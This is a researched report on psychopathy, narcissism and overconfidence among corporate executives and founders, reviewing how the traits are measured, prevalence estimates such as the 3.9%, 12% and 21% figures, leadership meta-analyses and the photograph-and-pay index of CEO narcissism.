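# Dark personality traits among corporate executives and technology founders

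## What the traits are and how they are measured

Dark traits are personality traits that involve disregard for other people's welfare. Everyone has them to some degree. Most research concerns psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which psychologists have studied together since 2002 as the "dark triad". Older work on psychopathy dealt mainly with prisoners, but newer work deals with ordinary life, including offices. Some researchers suspect that people with these traits rise further at work than others do.

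This report examines whether psychopathy, narcissism and overconfidence are more common among chief executives and company founders than among political leaders or the public and, if so, whether anything keeps the worst cases from reaching the top, as the need to win over many people might in politics. The answers matter most for the small group of people who control the companies developing the most capable AI models, because they have unusual power. The answers depend first on what researchers count as psychopathy or narcissism and how they measure it.

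### The three traits, and a fourth

Psychopathy combines callousness, lack of remorse and manipulation, often with boldness and impulsive or antisocial conduct. In the 1940s, the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described psychopaths as superficially charming people who felt little, and he did not think crime was essential to the condition. The psychologist Robert Hare developed the standard clinical instrument by studying prisoners, and criminal conduct came to carry more weight.

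Researchers still disagree about how to define psychopathy. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) compares four current models. Hare's model includes antisocial behaviour. Two of the others exclude it as a possible result of psychopathy, but include boldness, which covers social influence, fearlessness and calm under stress. This matters for executives because many boards want something close to boldness in a chief executive, and a test that includes it can raise the score of a manager who is merely calm under stress.

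Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with entitlement and a need for admiration. Besides the familiar grandiose kind, psychologists describe a vulnerable kind, with low self-esteem, touchiness and envy. Machiavellianism is a cynical view of people combined with calculated manipulation of them. In theory, it differs from psychopathy because it involves planning rather than acting on impulse, but questionnaires often fail to detect this difference. *A Critical Appraisal of the Dark-Triad Literature and Suggestions for Moving Forward* lists this problem among the field's neglected limitations.

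Adding sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, to the triad makes the "dark tetrad". Some psychologists now prefer the less moralising label "antagonistic" traits, as in *Self-Construal as a Predictor of Antagonistic Personality Traits*.

### Why the traits go together

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. In 2018, Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed that a single disposition, which they called the dark factor, or D, lies behind all of them. Someone high in D pursues personal gain while ignoring, accepting or seeking harm to others, and holds beliefs that justify doing so. The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* compares D to general intelligence, the common factor that Charles Spearman inferred about a century ago after finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well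 on others.

*Dark Factor of Personality* treats the separate traits as variants of one tendency. A psychopathic person may hardly notice the harm they do to others, a Machiavellian person notices it but does not care, and a sadist enjoys it.

The evidence comes from a bifactor model, a statistical method that splits the variation in people's answers into a part that all the questionnaires share, which is D, and a part specific to each questionnaire. Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023), in *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes*, applied it to 1,676 members of a German online panel who had completed scales for 16 dark traits. They estimated D from all 16 traits, then from each of 63,002 smaller combinations, and checked how closely the results matched. The correlation with the full 16-trait estimate was 0.90 for a typical set of four traits, but 0.85 for both the dark triad and the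 dark tetrad.

Narcissism was the main reason for the shortfall, at least as measured by a popular short questionnaire, which mostly captures a wish for admiration. That wish shares less with the common core than psychopathy or Machiavellianism does. People can want a lot of admiration without wishing others harm, so a finding that executives are narcissistic does not show that they are callous.

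*Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* describes the view that low Agreeableness or low Honesty-Humility explains the common core of dark traits better than D does. Agreeableness and Honesty-Humility are dimensions in general models of normal personality. The dispute is partly about labels, and a shared statistical factor does not prove a single cause.

### Why overconfidence is a different kind of thing

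Overconfidence is the error of judging one's ability, prospects or knowledge to be better than they are, and well-meaning people can make it.

A founder who is certain that the product will sell may also care about the twelve people building it. Such a founder might turn down an offer for the company, tell the staff that their jobs are safe, and put personal savings into the payroll. If the product then fails to sell, all twelve lose their jobs. A callous founder's staff might lose their jobs too, but because that founder knew the odds, or did not care to know them, and let the staff bear the loss. Better information might save the first company, but it would do little for the second founder's employees, because that founder's problem is not a lack of information.

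Overconfidence and callousness also require different measurements. To show overconfidence, a researcher has to compare the founder's belief with the facts, such as a sales forecast with the sales that followed. To show callousness, the researcher has to find out how much weight the founder gives to other people, which can't be inferred from the accuracy of the forecast.

Narcissism makes this harder, because its definition includes an inflated view of oneself. Sincerity does not rule it out, since highly narcissistic people often deceive themselves into believing their own story, according to *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A founder's grand claims are therefore weak evidence of either condition. How the founder treats people after the claims fail is probably better evidence.

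### Scores, diagnoses and thresholds

A trait score places a person on a scale, unlike a diagnosis, which is yes or no. Most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy runs along a continuum, with no natural gap between psychopaths and everyone else. Any percentage of "psychopaths" therefore depends on the cutoff score used.

Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has 20 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. Researchers usually call a person a psychopath at a score of 30 or more, though this cutoff is a convention, and someone who scores 30 may differ little from someone who scores 29. Some researchers use 25 to mark "possible" or subclinical psychopathy.

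The American diagnostic manual DSM-5 lists nine features of narcissistic personality disorder, including grandiosity, entitlement, exploitation of others and lack of empathy, and requires at least five for a diagnosis. *Can neuroscience help to understand narcissism?* cautions that even "pathological narcissism" and the formal diagnosis are not interchangeable terms. High narcissism scores among executives do not show that they have a disorder.

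### Four ways of measuring, and what goes wrong with each

**Clinical rating** is the most demanding method. For the PCL-R, a rater conducts a long interview and checks it against case files and other records, so the result does not rest on the person's word alone. Prisons keep such files, but companies have few comparable records. The PCL-R was also developed for use with prisoners, and three of its items, which account for six of the 40 points, concern juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's crimes. An executive with no criminal record may therefore score low for reasons that have little to do with conscience. A shorter 12-item version does not use outside records, so it protects less well against a good liar.

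**Self-report** questionnaires, in which people rate how well statements describe them, are cheap, and researchers can collect thousands of answers in a week. But manipulative people may fake their answers. Walker, Double and colleagues (2022), in *How much can people fake on the dark triad?*, pooled experiments in which researchers told participants to make a good or bad impression. Psychopathy scores fell by a modest 0.40 standard deviations when participants were asked to look good and rose by 1.88 when they were asked to look bad. Findings for narcissism and Machiavellianism were inconsistent, and some effects were the opposite of what the reviewers expected.

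An experiment by Bojana Dinić and Irena Boskovic suggests one reason. They had 104 people in Serbia fill in the same questionnaire twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job (Dolan, 2026, *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good*). When participants answered as applicants, their psychopathy and sadism scores fell, their narcissism scores rose, and their Machiavellianism scores did not change. They apparently thought employers like self-importance. Most of them were young women and no real job was at stake, so the size of the effect may differ among executives. If the direction is the same, a company that screens candidates by questionnaire will miss some callousness and overestimate narcissism.

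Anonymous surveys give people less reason to pretend. *What is malevolence?* analyses a public dataset of more than 37,000 people, nearly 17% of whom agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Recent studies also find that people have at least partial insight into their dark traits, although Cleckley believed that psychopaths could not see themselves as others do. Self-report is therefore more useful for research than for hiring, where the people of most concern have the strongest motive to lie.

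**Ratings by acquaintances** replace the person's own account with those of colleagues, subordinates, friends or a spouse, who have seen the person on bad days. Raters in different positions see different behavior, so a manager who flatters superiors and bullies juniors will get quite different ratings from the two groups. Friendship and grudges distort ratings, as does fear when the person rated can dismiss the rater. Ratings made soon after meeting someone can also mislead, because narcissistic people can be especially likeable at first.

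Researchers use **inference at a distance** when subjects will not take part, as is usually the case with chief executives and presidents. They score speeches, letters and biographies, or measure indirect signs such as the size of an executive's photograph in the annual report. Public material is partly written by press offices, and raters generally know how the leader's career turned out. A crude sign may still carry some information when averaged over hundreds of leaders, but it is a poor basis for judging one named person.

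In 1964, *Fact* magazine asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president, was psychologically fit for office. Of the 2,417 who responded, 1,189 called him unfit, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule*. Goldwater later won a defamation suit against the magazine, and the profession responded with the "Goldwater rule". According to the association's *The Goldwater Rule*, psychiatrists may discuss psychiatric issues in general, but it is unethical for them to offer a professional opinion on a public figure without an examination and proper authorization. The rule also bars them from declaring an unexamined politician healthy.

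Not all psychiatrists accept the Goldwater rule. Claire Pouncey, a Philadelphia psychiatrist, told Psychiatric News (2017) that it is closer to etiquette than to an enforceable moral principle, and that it is itself unethical when it works as a gag. Her argument about a doctor's duty to warn the public is serious, but it does not make diagnosis at a distance any more accurate. The 1964 poll gives little reason for confidence in such diagnoses, since about half of the respondents judged the candidate unfit and the other half did not.

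### How common the traits are

A base rate is how common a trait is, at a stated threshold, in the comparison population. For psychopathy, the main source is *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), which combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults. Its overall estimate was 4.5%, but the figure varies greatly with the instrument and the people sampled.

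| Samples included | Estimated rate of psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6 to 7.9% |
| PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| Community adults | 1.9% | 0 to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
| People in organisations | 12.9% | 3.2 to 24.7% |

Estimates from single samples ranged from 0 to 21%, and almost none of that spread looks like chance, so the 4.5% is an average of studies that were not measuring quite the same thing. The 12.9% for organisations has a wide interval because it comes from only three samples, with 668 people in total. Those people included procurement and advertising staff as well as managers and executives, so the figure is not an estimate for chief executives. The students may really be four times as likely to be psychopaths as other adults, but it seems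 at least as likely that the questionnaires and cut-offs work differently with them.

A 2022 Spanish study by Sanz-García and colleagues suggests that self-report doesn't always inflate estimates of how common psychopathy is. They gave 682 adults a self-report questionnaire on general personality and applied six definitions drawn from competing models of psychopathy. Under most of these definitions, a person counted as a clinical case only if they scored at least one standard deviation from the average on three-quarters of the relevant traits. About 0.55% did, or roughly four people. Relaxing the requirement to 60% of the traits brought in subclinical cases, at about 1.65%. The strictness of the rule seems to have affected the estimates at least as much as the type of test did.

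Estimates of how common narcissistic personality disorder is vary just as much within a single survey. In the 2000s, interviewers for a large national study of US adults asked about each symptom and then whether it had ever troubled the person or caused problems with work, family or others. The original analysis, *Narcissistic Personality Disorder* (2008), required five symptoms, only one of which had to have caused trouble, and put the rate at 6.2%. A later reanalysis counted a symptom only if it had itself caused distress or difficulty, and the rate fell to 1.0%.

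Neither rule is clearly right. The stricter one fits the idea that a disorder must impair someone's life, but it leaves out people whose grandiosity has never caused them problems. *What is malevolence?* argues that these people are more worrying where power is concerned. A chief executive whose self-importance has brought only money and promotion could have every symptom and still not be counted.

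Claims about how many times more common psychopathy is in organisations can therefore mislead, because the multiple depends on the baseline. Within a single meta-analysis, the 12.9% rate for organisations is about three times the overall rate of 4.5%, about seven times the rate among community adults, and about eleven times the PCL-R rate.

Using the same instrument for both groups removes most of the problem, but the cut-off still matters. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve and executives average half a standard deviation above everyone else. If 1% of the public scores above the cut-off, about 3.4% of executives do, more than three times the public's rate. If the cut-off is lowered so that 10% of the public scores above it, about 22% of executives do, only a little over double the public's rate, even though everyone's scores are the same. A claim such as "four times the normal rate" is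 therefore meaningful only if researchers measured both groups with the same instrument, under similar conditions and with the same cut-off. The best-known figures for executives, which range from 3.9% to one in five, can count as evidence that business attracts or promotes psychopaths only if they meet those conditions.

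## Psychopathy among executives

The 3.9% figure comes from a study that used the PCL-R on managers instead of prisoners. Few researchers have managed this, because companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity if an outsider assesses their staff for psychopathy. Paul Babiak had an advantage because seven US companies already employed him as a leadership consultant. They gave him access to their records on condition that he pooled the data and did not share the results with anyone at the companies.

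### Eight people out of 203

Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, studied 203 people whose companies had picked them for management development programmes. The group included 51 vice presidents and 21 chief executives, presidents or division presidents, but also non-executives, among them 42 supervisors and managers and 45 people who managed nobody.

Babiak rated every participant himself. He had interviewed each of them, watched them at work, talked to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and read their personnel files, in some cases for as long as two years. He left out two items about criminal history that did not apply to office workers, and scaled up the scores on the other 18 to the usual 40 points.

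Eight people, or 3.9%, scored 30 or more, and a ninth person scored at least 25. The highest score was 34. Four-fifths of the others scored between 0 and 3. The mean was 3.6, compared with about 22 for male offenders.

To compare the managers with the public, the researchers converted the managers' scores to the scale of the PCL-R's 12-item screening version, which other researchers had used on a community sample in the United States.

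| Score on the 24-point screening scale | Corporate sample | Community sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| 13 or more ("possible" psychopathy) | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 18 or more (equivalent to 30 on the PCL-R) | 3% | 0.2% |

The typical manager was therefore slightly less psychopathic than the typical member of the public, but the corporate group had more people at the extreme. The last row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison. It is still rough, but it is a better guide than the popular comparison of 3% or 4% of managers with 1% of the public, which mixes results from different instruments. The conversion multiplies each score by 24/40, so a 30 becomes an 18, and the paper does not explain why 3.9% of people met one cut-off but 3% met the other. The community rate of 0.2% is one person in 500, so it probably rests on very few people, and the ratio of fifteen to one could change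 greatly if a second study found two or three more.

The corporate figure is also uncertain. For 8 people out of 203, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 8%. That interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and the 203 were not a random sample of managers. They worked for companies that had hired a consultant whose work included coaching managers through conflicts and repairing teams with low morale, and such companies may have more difficult managers than most.

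The larger worry is that one man did all the rating. He discussed some scores with his co-author Robert Hare, but nobody else rated the participants independently. Each participant's scores on different items agreed very closely. A real syndrome would produce that pattern, but so would a rater whose overall opinion of a person influenced every score. A second rater could have distinguished between these explanations.

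### Rank and reputation

High scorers did not cluster near the top, as they would if psychopathic people rose further than others. PCL-R score had almost no correlation with rank (0.02), and scores were also unrelated to whether the company had marked someone as a "high potential" candidate. Babiak and colleagues give the ranks of seven of the nine highest scorers: two vice presidents, two directors, two managers or supervisors, and one in some other management post.

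That absence is weak evidence because the study included only 21 people at that level. At a rate of 3.9%, one would expect fewer than one of them to score above the threshold. Even if none did, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among chief executives would run from zero to about 16%. The study therefore cannot show whether psychopathy is more common among chief executives than among other managers, although people often cite it for that purpose.

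The correlation with rank also cannot show whether psychopathic traits help people get into the programme, because everyone in the sample had already impressed an employer enough to be selected. If the traits helped only at that stage, the correlation would still be about zero. The paper's closing remark that "sour cream will continue to rise to the top" goes beyond its data. Fradera (2013) went further in *Workplace psychopathy*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, and reported that high scorers tended to hold higher positions, which the correlation does not show.

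The more interesting result concerns what colleagues thought. For 140 of the participants, the companies had collected anonymous ratings from between five and ten people who worked with them, and for most they also had a formal appraisal, usually by the immediate boss. The correlations with the PCL-R score were:

| Rating | Correlation with PCL-R score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
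| Creativity and innovation | 0.27 |
| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | -0.41 |
| Management style | -0.49 |
| Being a team player | -0.71 |

People with higher scores came across as better communicators with bigger ideas, and as much worse to work with. A correlation of -0.71 is very large for personality research. Some of it may come from shared informants. Babiak talked to supervisors, peers and subordinates before he rated anyone, and may have heard the same complaints that appeared in the anonymous forms. The positive correlations are harder to explain, because a rater who scored people on dislike alone would be unlikely to give high psychopathy scores to those whom colleagues admired as communicators.

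### Where "one in five CEOs" came from

In September 2016, Nathan Brooks, a forensic psychologist finishing a doctorate at Bond University in Australia, presented a study of 261 supply chain management professionals at a psychology congress in Melbourne. He had conducted it with Katarina Fritzon of Bond and Simon Croom of the University of San Diego. The Australian Psychological Society's press release, *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, reported that 21% had "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits, which it compared to the proportion in prisons.

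ZME Science reported that as many as one in five CEOs might be psychopathic, although the survey it described in the next paragraph was of supply-chain professionals. Buyers and logistics managers may resemble chief executives in some ways, but a rate found among them does not establish the rate among chief executives.

According to Procurious' *Is Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?*, an article for people in the purchasing trade, the survey used a questionnaire, and 55 of the 261 people (21%) passed its threshold. The main difficulty is what the threshold means rather than chance, since the 95% interval is about 17% to 26%. The same research group, Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues, published a study of a corporate sample that year. *Problem personalities in the workplace* used the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised, a self-report questionnaire that counts boldness towards the total,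 along with a new questionnaire the group developed for business settings.

*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* reports another survey, in which 3,387 people completed a short form of the same inventory and said how many leadership positions they had held. The number of positions had a correlation of 0.15 with fearless dominance, the part that captures boldness, and 0.05 with coldheartedness. Both correlations are small, but people who had led more often differed from others mostly in being bolder.

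The rate among the 261 professionals cannot be compared directly with the rate in prisons, because the professionals were assessed with a questionnaire and the usual figures for prisoners come from the PCL-R. In the offender data that Babiak and colleagues cite, about 15% of men score 30 or more on the PCL-R. Nobody knows how many of the professionals would have reached that score, or how many prisoners would have passed the questionnaire's threshold.

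The retraction that some people now cite to dismiss the one-in-five claim had nothing to do with the number. According to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, the retracted paper was a review article by Fritzon and Brooks that appeared in *Crime Psychology Review* a week after the talk. A doctoral student at another university had found sentences in it that resembled her own thesis, which Fritzon had examined. Fritzon blamed carelessness. She said that pages from two theses had become mixed up on her desk or in the print room, that she had meant to paraphrase Brooks, and that he had done nothing wrong. Bond University investigated and recommended retraction, and the journal withdrew the paper in June 2017.

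Nobody re-examined the survey during the retraction, so the retraction is not evidence for or against the 21% figure. The reasons to doubt the figure are the survey's sample and questionnaire.

### The 12% figure

Croom (2021) wrote in a Fortune opinion article, *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths*, that 12% of senior corporate leaders display "a range of psychopathic traits", up to twelve times the rate in the general population. The headline makes a stronger claim by calling these leaders psychopaths. The article names no paper, sample or cut-off, so readers cannot check the figure from it.

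The most likely source is a paper from the same year, *Personality Pathology and the Dark Side of Buyer–Supplier Relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021). It studied two groups of executives, one of them entirely from procurement, and found more psychopathic traits than the few earlier corporate studies had. It also found a significant relationship between psychopathy and seniority, whereas Babiak's sample showed zero correlation. The difference could be real, or it could come from the instruments, because scores on a measure that gives weight to boldness would tend to rise with rank even if callousness did not.

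The "twelve times" figure depends on a baseline of 1%, and would be less than three times against the pooled 4.5%. The 12% is close to the pooled 12.9% for people in organisations, but that estimate also includes data from procurement staff, so the two may not be independent. These numbers have been repeated, and by 2022 Sanz-García and colleagues could cite warnings in scientific publications that psychopathy reached 12% or even 21% in some parts of the general population.

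### Managers and Broadmoor patients

The claim that bosses are more disordered than criminals comes from an older study, *Disordered personalities at work* (Board and Fritzon, 2005). The researchers recruited senior managers and chief executives from leading British companies through business contacts. Of the 51 who agreed to take part, 39 did, all of them men. They answered a true-or-false questionnaire with a separate scale for each of 11 personality disorders. The researchers compared their average scores with those of 1,085 male patients from Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital in England, and with published scores for 475 ordinary psychiatric patients.

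| Scale | Managers | Broadmoor, "psychopathic disorder" | Broadmoor, mental illness | Psychiatric patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histrionic | 13.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| Narcissistic | 15.6 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Compulsive | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Antisocial | 8.6 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| Borderline | 9.2 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| Paranoid | 5.8 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 8.6 |

The managers scored significantly higher than all three patient groups only on the histrionic scale, which covers attention-seeking and superficial charm. The differences on the narcissistic and compulsive scales were small enough to be due to chance. The managers scored well below all three groups on the antisocial scale, which covers aggression, irresponsibility and lack of remorse.

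Board and Fritzon read this as the emotional side of psychopathy without the deviant behaviour. But none of the 11 scales measures psychopathy, and inferring it from histrionic and narcissistic answers takes several steps. "Psychopathic disorder" was a term in English law for certain detained patients, and Board and Fritzon warn readers not to confuse it with Cleckley's concept. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary working men. Patients in a secure hospital are often withdrawn, so 39 bus drivers or teachers might also have outscored them on a scale where sociable answers raise the score.

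The NZ Herald reported that there was now scientific evidence that "many bosses are psychopaths". The researchers had warned that results from so small a sample might not replicate. They mainly wanted to show that personality disorders lie on a continuum with normal personality, and comparing managers with patients suits that purpose better than it supports the Herald's claim.

### Psychopathic traits and becoming a leader

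All these studies try to count people who score above a threshold. Other researchers have asked whether psychopathic traits correlate with leadership across the whole range of scores, an approach that can draw on far more data. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 independent samples and separated leader emergence (being chosen or seen as a leader) from effectiveness (leading well).

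Landay and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and emergence as a leader, and a weak negative one with leadership effectiveness. They also found a moderate negative correlation with "transformational" leadership, a style in which leaders inspire their followers and take an interest in their development. They concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders may be overblown. Credé told Iowa State University that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

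The averages combine different results for men and women. Men with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and were rated slightly more effective. In women, these tendencies had almost no relation to emergence and were associated with lower effectiveness. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms call this a double standard, in which men sometimes benefit from behaviour that counts against women. They may be right, but most measures of effectiveness were ratings by bosses, colleagues and subordinates. The correlations alone therefore cannot show whether raters judge the same conduct differently or men and women express the traits differently.

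The relationships were also slightly curved. The two researchers suggest that leaders may do best with a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies, enough to make hard decisions but not so much that they are too reckless or nasty for people to follow. Boldness probably accounts for much of the rising part of the curve. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a 2026 review of dark traits in organisations, notes that studies link boldness to effective leadership, while other psychopathic traits predict abusive supervision and unethical decisions. Most of that research uses one-off surveys in which people describe themselves, so it cannot show whether the boldness or the job came first.

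Self-selection could explain part of the correlation between psychopathy and becoming a leader. People who want power over others may apply for promotion more often, and a neutral employer would then promote more of them. The correlation therefore does not show that companies prefer psychopathic candidates.

### How a weak link affects the extreme

A weak correlation can sound like no correlation, but the people of most concern are the few leaders with extreme scores rather than average leaders. The effect on that group can be roughly estimated.

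Suppose that 10% of people are leaders, and that the correlation between being a leader and a psychopathy score is 0.07. Leaders would then average 0.21 standard deviations above the population mean (0.07 × √(0.9/0.1) = 0.21). If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off for the top 1% of the population is 2.33 standard deviations above the population mean. That cut-off is only about 2.12 standard deviations above the leaders' mean, so about 1.7% of leaders would score above it.

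Among 1,000 leaders, about 17 would be in the population's top 1% for psychopathy, compared with 10 expected by chance. The ratio is larger at greater extremes, with leaders about twice as likely as the public to be in the top 0.1%. So the link can be too weak to help anyone judge a particular manager and still add appreciably to the number of extreme cases across an economy.

The calculation assumes that leaders' scores follow a bell curve with nearly the same spread as everyone else's, but in Babiak's sample most people scored near zero and a few scored very high. It also assumes that the link is equally strong at every level. If the curve that Landay and her colleagues found bends downwards at the top, because very callous people put others off, the true share would be lower.

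The estimate also depends on how exclusive the role is. If only 1% of people held it and the correlation were still 0.07, the same calculation would place about 5% of them in the top 1% on the trait. But a correlation with a yes-or-no category usually shrinks as the category gets rarer. If the underlying association between the trait and the role stayed the same as in the first example, the share would be nearer 2%. Samples of supervisors and students in group exercises are not enough to determine which figure is closer for chief executives, and nobody has given the PCL-R to a large random sample of them.

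### Whether bad performance stops them

There is now stronger evidence that psychopathic people do their jobs worse, which would give employers a reason to stop promoting them even if they never think about character. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples from six decades of research on the three traits and found that psychopathy was only weakly associated with worse job performance. *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) had 166 samples on psychopathy alone, with 49,350 people, and found substantial relationships. People with more psychopathic traits did their core tasks less well, helped colleagues less, and did more to damage the organisation, for example by bullying or neglecting their duties.

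The newer analysis benefits from many more recent studies of psychopathy at work. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, points out that the results are associations and do not show how the traits lead to the behaviour.

Roth and Klehe also distinguish primary psychopathy, which is cold, fearless and dominant, from secondary psychopathy, which is impulsive, hostile and easily upset. Most of the harmful effects were stronger for the secondary kind. A company that promotes on results should filter out many of the impulsive people before they reach the top, because their failures are easy to see, but fewer of the cold and controlled ones. That would fit with the low antisocial scores of the British managers, though it is an inference, and no one has tested it by following a group of recruits through their careers.

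Psychopathic leaders may do more damage when they have more power. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse study finds* (2023) describes research by Iris Kranefeld on middle managers in Germany. Meanness, the callous and aggressive part of psychopathy, was associated with worse team performance when the leader had more power. If the same is true of executives, the harm would be greatest in the most senior jobs, where the fewest people can object.

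Poor performance often had no consequences in Babiak's seven companies. The managers with high PCL-R scores had poor appraisals and poor ratings from colleagues, and the companies had these on file when they chose the managers for development. Babiak and colleagues suggest that bad reviews seldom change senior people's minds once they decide someone is a future leader, and that charm and fluent presentation help sustain that belief. During the study, the companies dismissed two of the 203 participants for poor performance, neither of whom had a high score. They put two high scorers on probation, one for conflict with his boss and one for poor technical work. Both kept their jobs, at least temporarily, and took legal action against their employers.

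## Narcissism among chief executives

The charm and fluent presentation that seem to have protected high scorers in Babiak's companies are also typical of narcissists, and researchers have studied narcissism in chief executives far more than psychopathy. Most of them have examined whether more narcissistic chief executives run their companies differently from less narcissistic ones. Such comparisons can't show whether chief executives are more narcissistic than the general public, though people often cite the results as evidence that they are.

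The standard questionnaire is the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI), which asks people to choose between paired statements such as "I like to be the center of attention" and "I prefer to blend in with the crowd". The heads of large companies rarely agree to fill it in, so researchers look for signs of narcissism in public documents instead.

### An index made from photographs and pay

In *It's all about me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives in the US computer hardware and software industries between 1992 and 2004. They scored each one on five signs:

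- **Photograph.** A picture of the chief executive alone, filling more than half a page of the annual report, earned 4 points. A smaller one earned 3, a picture with other executives 2, and no picture 1.
- **Press releases.** They counted how often the chief executive's name appeared per thousand words.
- **Pronouns.** They counted words such as "I", "me" and "my" in interviews.
- **Cash pay.** They divided the chief executive's salary and bonus by those of the second-highest-paid executive.
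- **Other pay.** They did the same for shares, options and deferred income.

They put the five signs on a common scale and averaged them. The average chief executive in any sample therefore scores about zero, so the index cannot show whether chief executives as a group differ from the public.

Chief executives with higher narcissism scores changed their companies' strategies more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies' performance was also more extreme and fluctuated more. In a follow-up, *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) studied how narcissistic chief executives' appetite for risk responds to success and failure. They dropped the use of first-person pronouns from their measure of narcissism, as most later researchers have done, often because it agreed poorly with the other signs or too few interviews were available.

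More than half of the articles on narcissism in chief executives relied on the index or a close variant, according to *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*, a 2020 review by Cragun, Olsen and Wright that identifies five ways of measuring the trait. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have linked narcissism in chief executives to higher research spending, radical new products, aggressive tax avoidance, lawsuits and slow recovery from crises. They have also linked it to more managerial fraud in one study and to less corporate misconduct in another, which suggests that some of these findings are wrong or that the studies were not all measuring the same thing.

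### The case against the index

The signs in a good index should rise and fall together. Researchers usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha and want a value of at least 0.7. The 2007 study reached 0.75, but a reviewer of 43 studies, covering 14,956 chief executives, found acceptable figures in only six, which together covered 791 people. The other 37 had unacceptable reliability or reported no evidence of reliability. Ten studies cited Chatterjee and Hambrick's work to justify their measure but used only one sign. The reviewer then followed the original procedures with three new samples of chief executives and could not get acceptable results.

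Even a consistent index could be measuring something other than narcissism, such as success. Two researchers at the University of Mannheim tested this by having people make the choices that go into the index. They recruited 601 adults online and asked them to play the head of one of the 500 largest US companies for three simulated years. Each year opened with good, middling or bad financial results. The players then chose a photograph for the annual report, set their own pay and that of the second-highest-paid executive, and picked passages for press releases, some of which quoted them. Afterwards they filled in the NPI. The researchers also ran a shorter version with 97 managing directors and chief executives in Germany, most of whom led companies with 50 or fewer employees.

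The index had a correlation of 0.26 with the NPI in the online group and 0.15 among the German directors, though the latter could easily be due to chance. Online players scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on the index after a good simulated year than after a bad one, meaning they gave themselves more prominence. The German directors gave themselves more prominence after a bad year. The researchers speculated that German managers may feel more obliged to take the blame in public.

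The players' personalities had not changed from one year to the next. If real American chief executives behave like the online group, some of the published links between narcissism and company performance may run in the opposite direction. A chief executive may take a full-page photograph and a larger share of the pay because the company had a good year, and a researcher may mistake these for signs of narcissism that led to the good results.

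### The defence, and a newer measure

The practical defence of the index is that chief executives do not answer questionnaires, so there is often no other measure. Outside judges have also tended to agree with it. In the 2007 study, five securities analysts read a short definition of narcissism and rated 39 of the chief executives, and their ratings correlated with the index at 0.82. In later work, two psychologists watched interviews with 24 chief executives, and the correlation was 0.84. Both figures are far higher than 0.26, and they concern real heads of large companies.

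The checks were small, though, and the analysts may have been judging a public image that the photographs and press releases had helped create. Another team's measure of narcissism, based on ratings of video clips, had a correlation of only 0.40 with the index.

A better defence of the index is that the Mannheim simulation copied it badly. Its internal consistency (alpha) among the online players was only 0.17. A measure that inconsistent could hardly correlate above 0.39 with the NPI (√(0.17 × 0.91), where 0.91 is the NPI's own reliability), so the correlation of 0.26 may be a respectable result for the idea behind the index. But many published studies also used unreliable versions of the index, so they too would have trouble detecting narcissism.

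Junge and colleagues tried to build a more consistent measure from LinkedIn profiles. They counted the pictures of the executive on each profile, the words in the "About" section, and the jobs, skills and credentials listed. They looked for the profiles of 14,115 executives at large and medium-sized US companies and found 11,705. The five counts had an internal consistency (alpha) of 0.80. In a sample of 147 chief executives, the new measure correlated at 0.54 with the original index and 0.62 with its later version.

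The team gave zero on every count to the 17% of executives who had no LinkedIn profile, reasoning that a narcissist would want one. Some of them may be too well known to need one. This scoring also makes the measure look more consistent, because anyone without a profile scores equally low on all five counts. Without those cases, the correlations with the older index fell to about 0.5. The team tested the measure mostly against other indirect measures rather than a questionnaire or colleagues' opinions, so the new measure and the ones it was tested against could share the same fault. A long list of jobs may reflect a long career as well as vanity.

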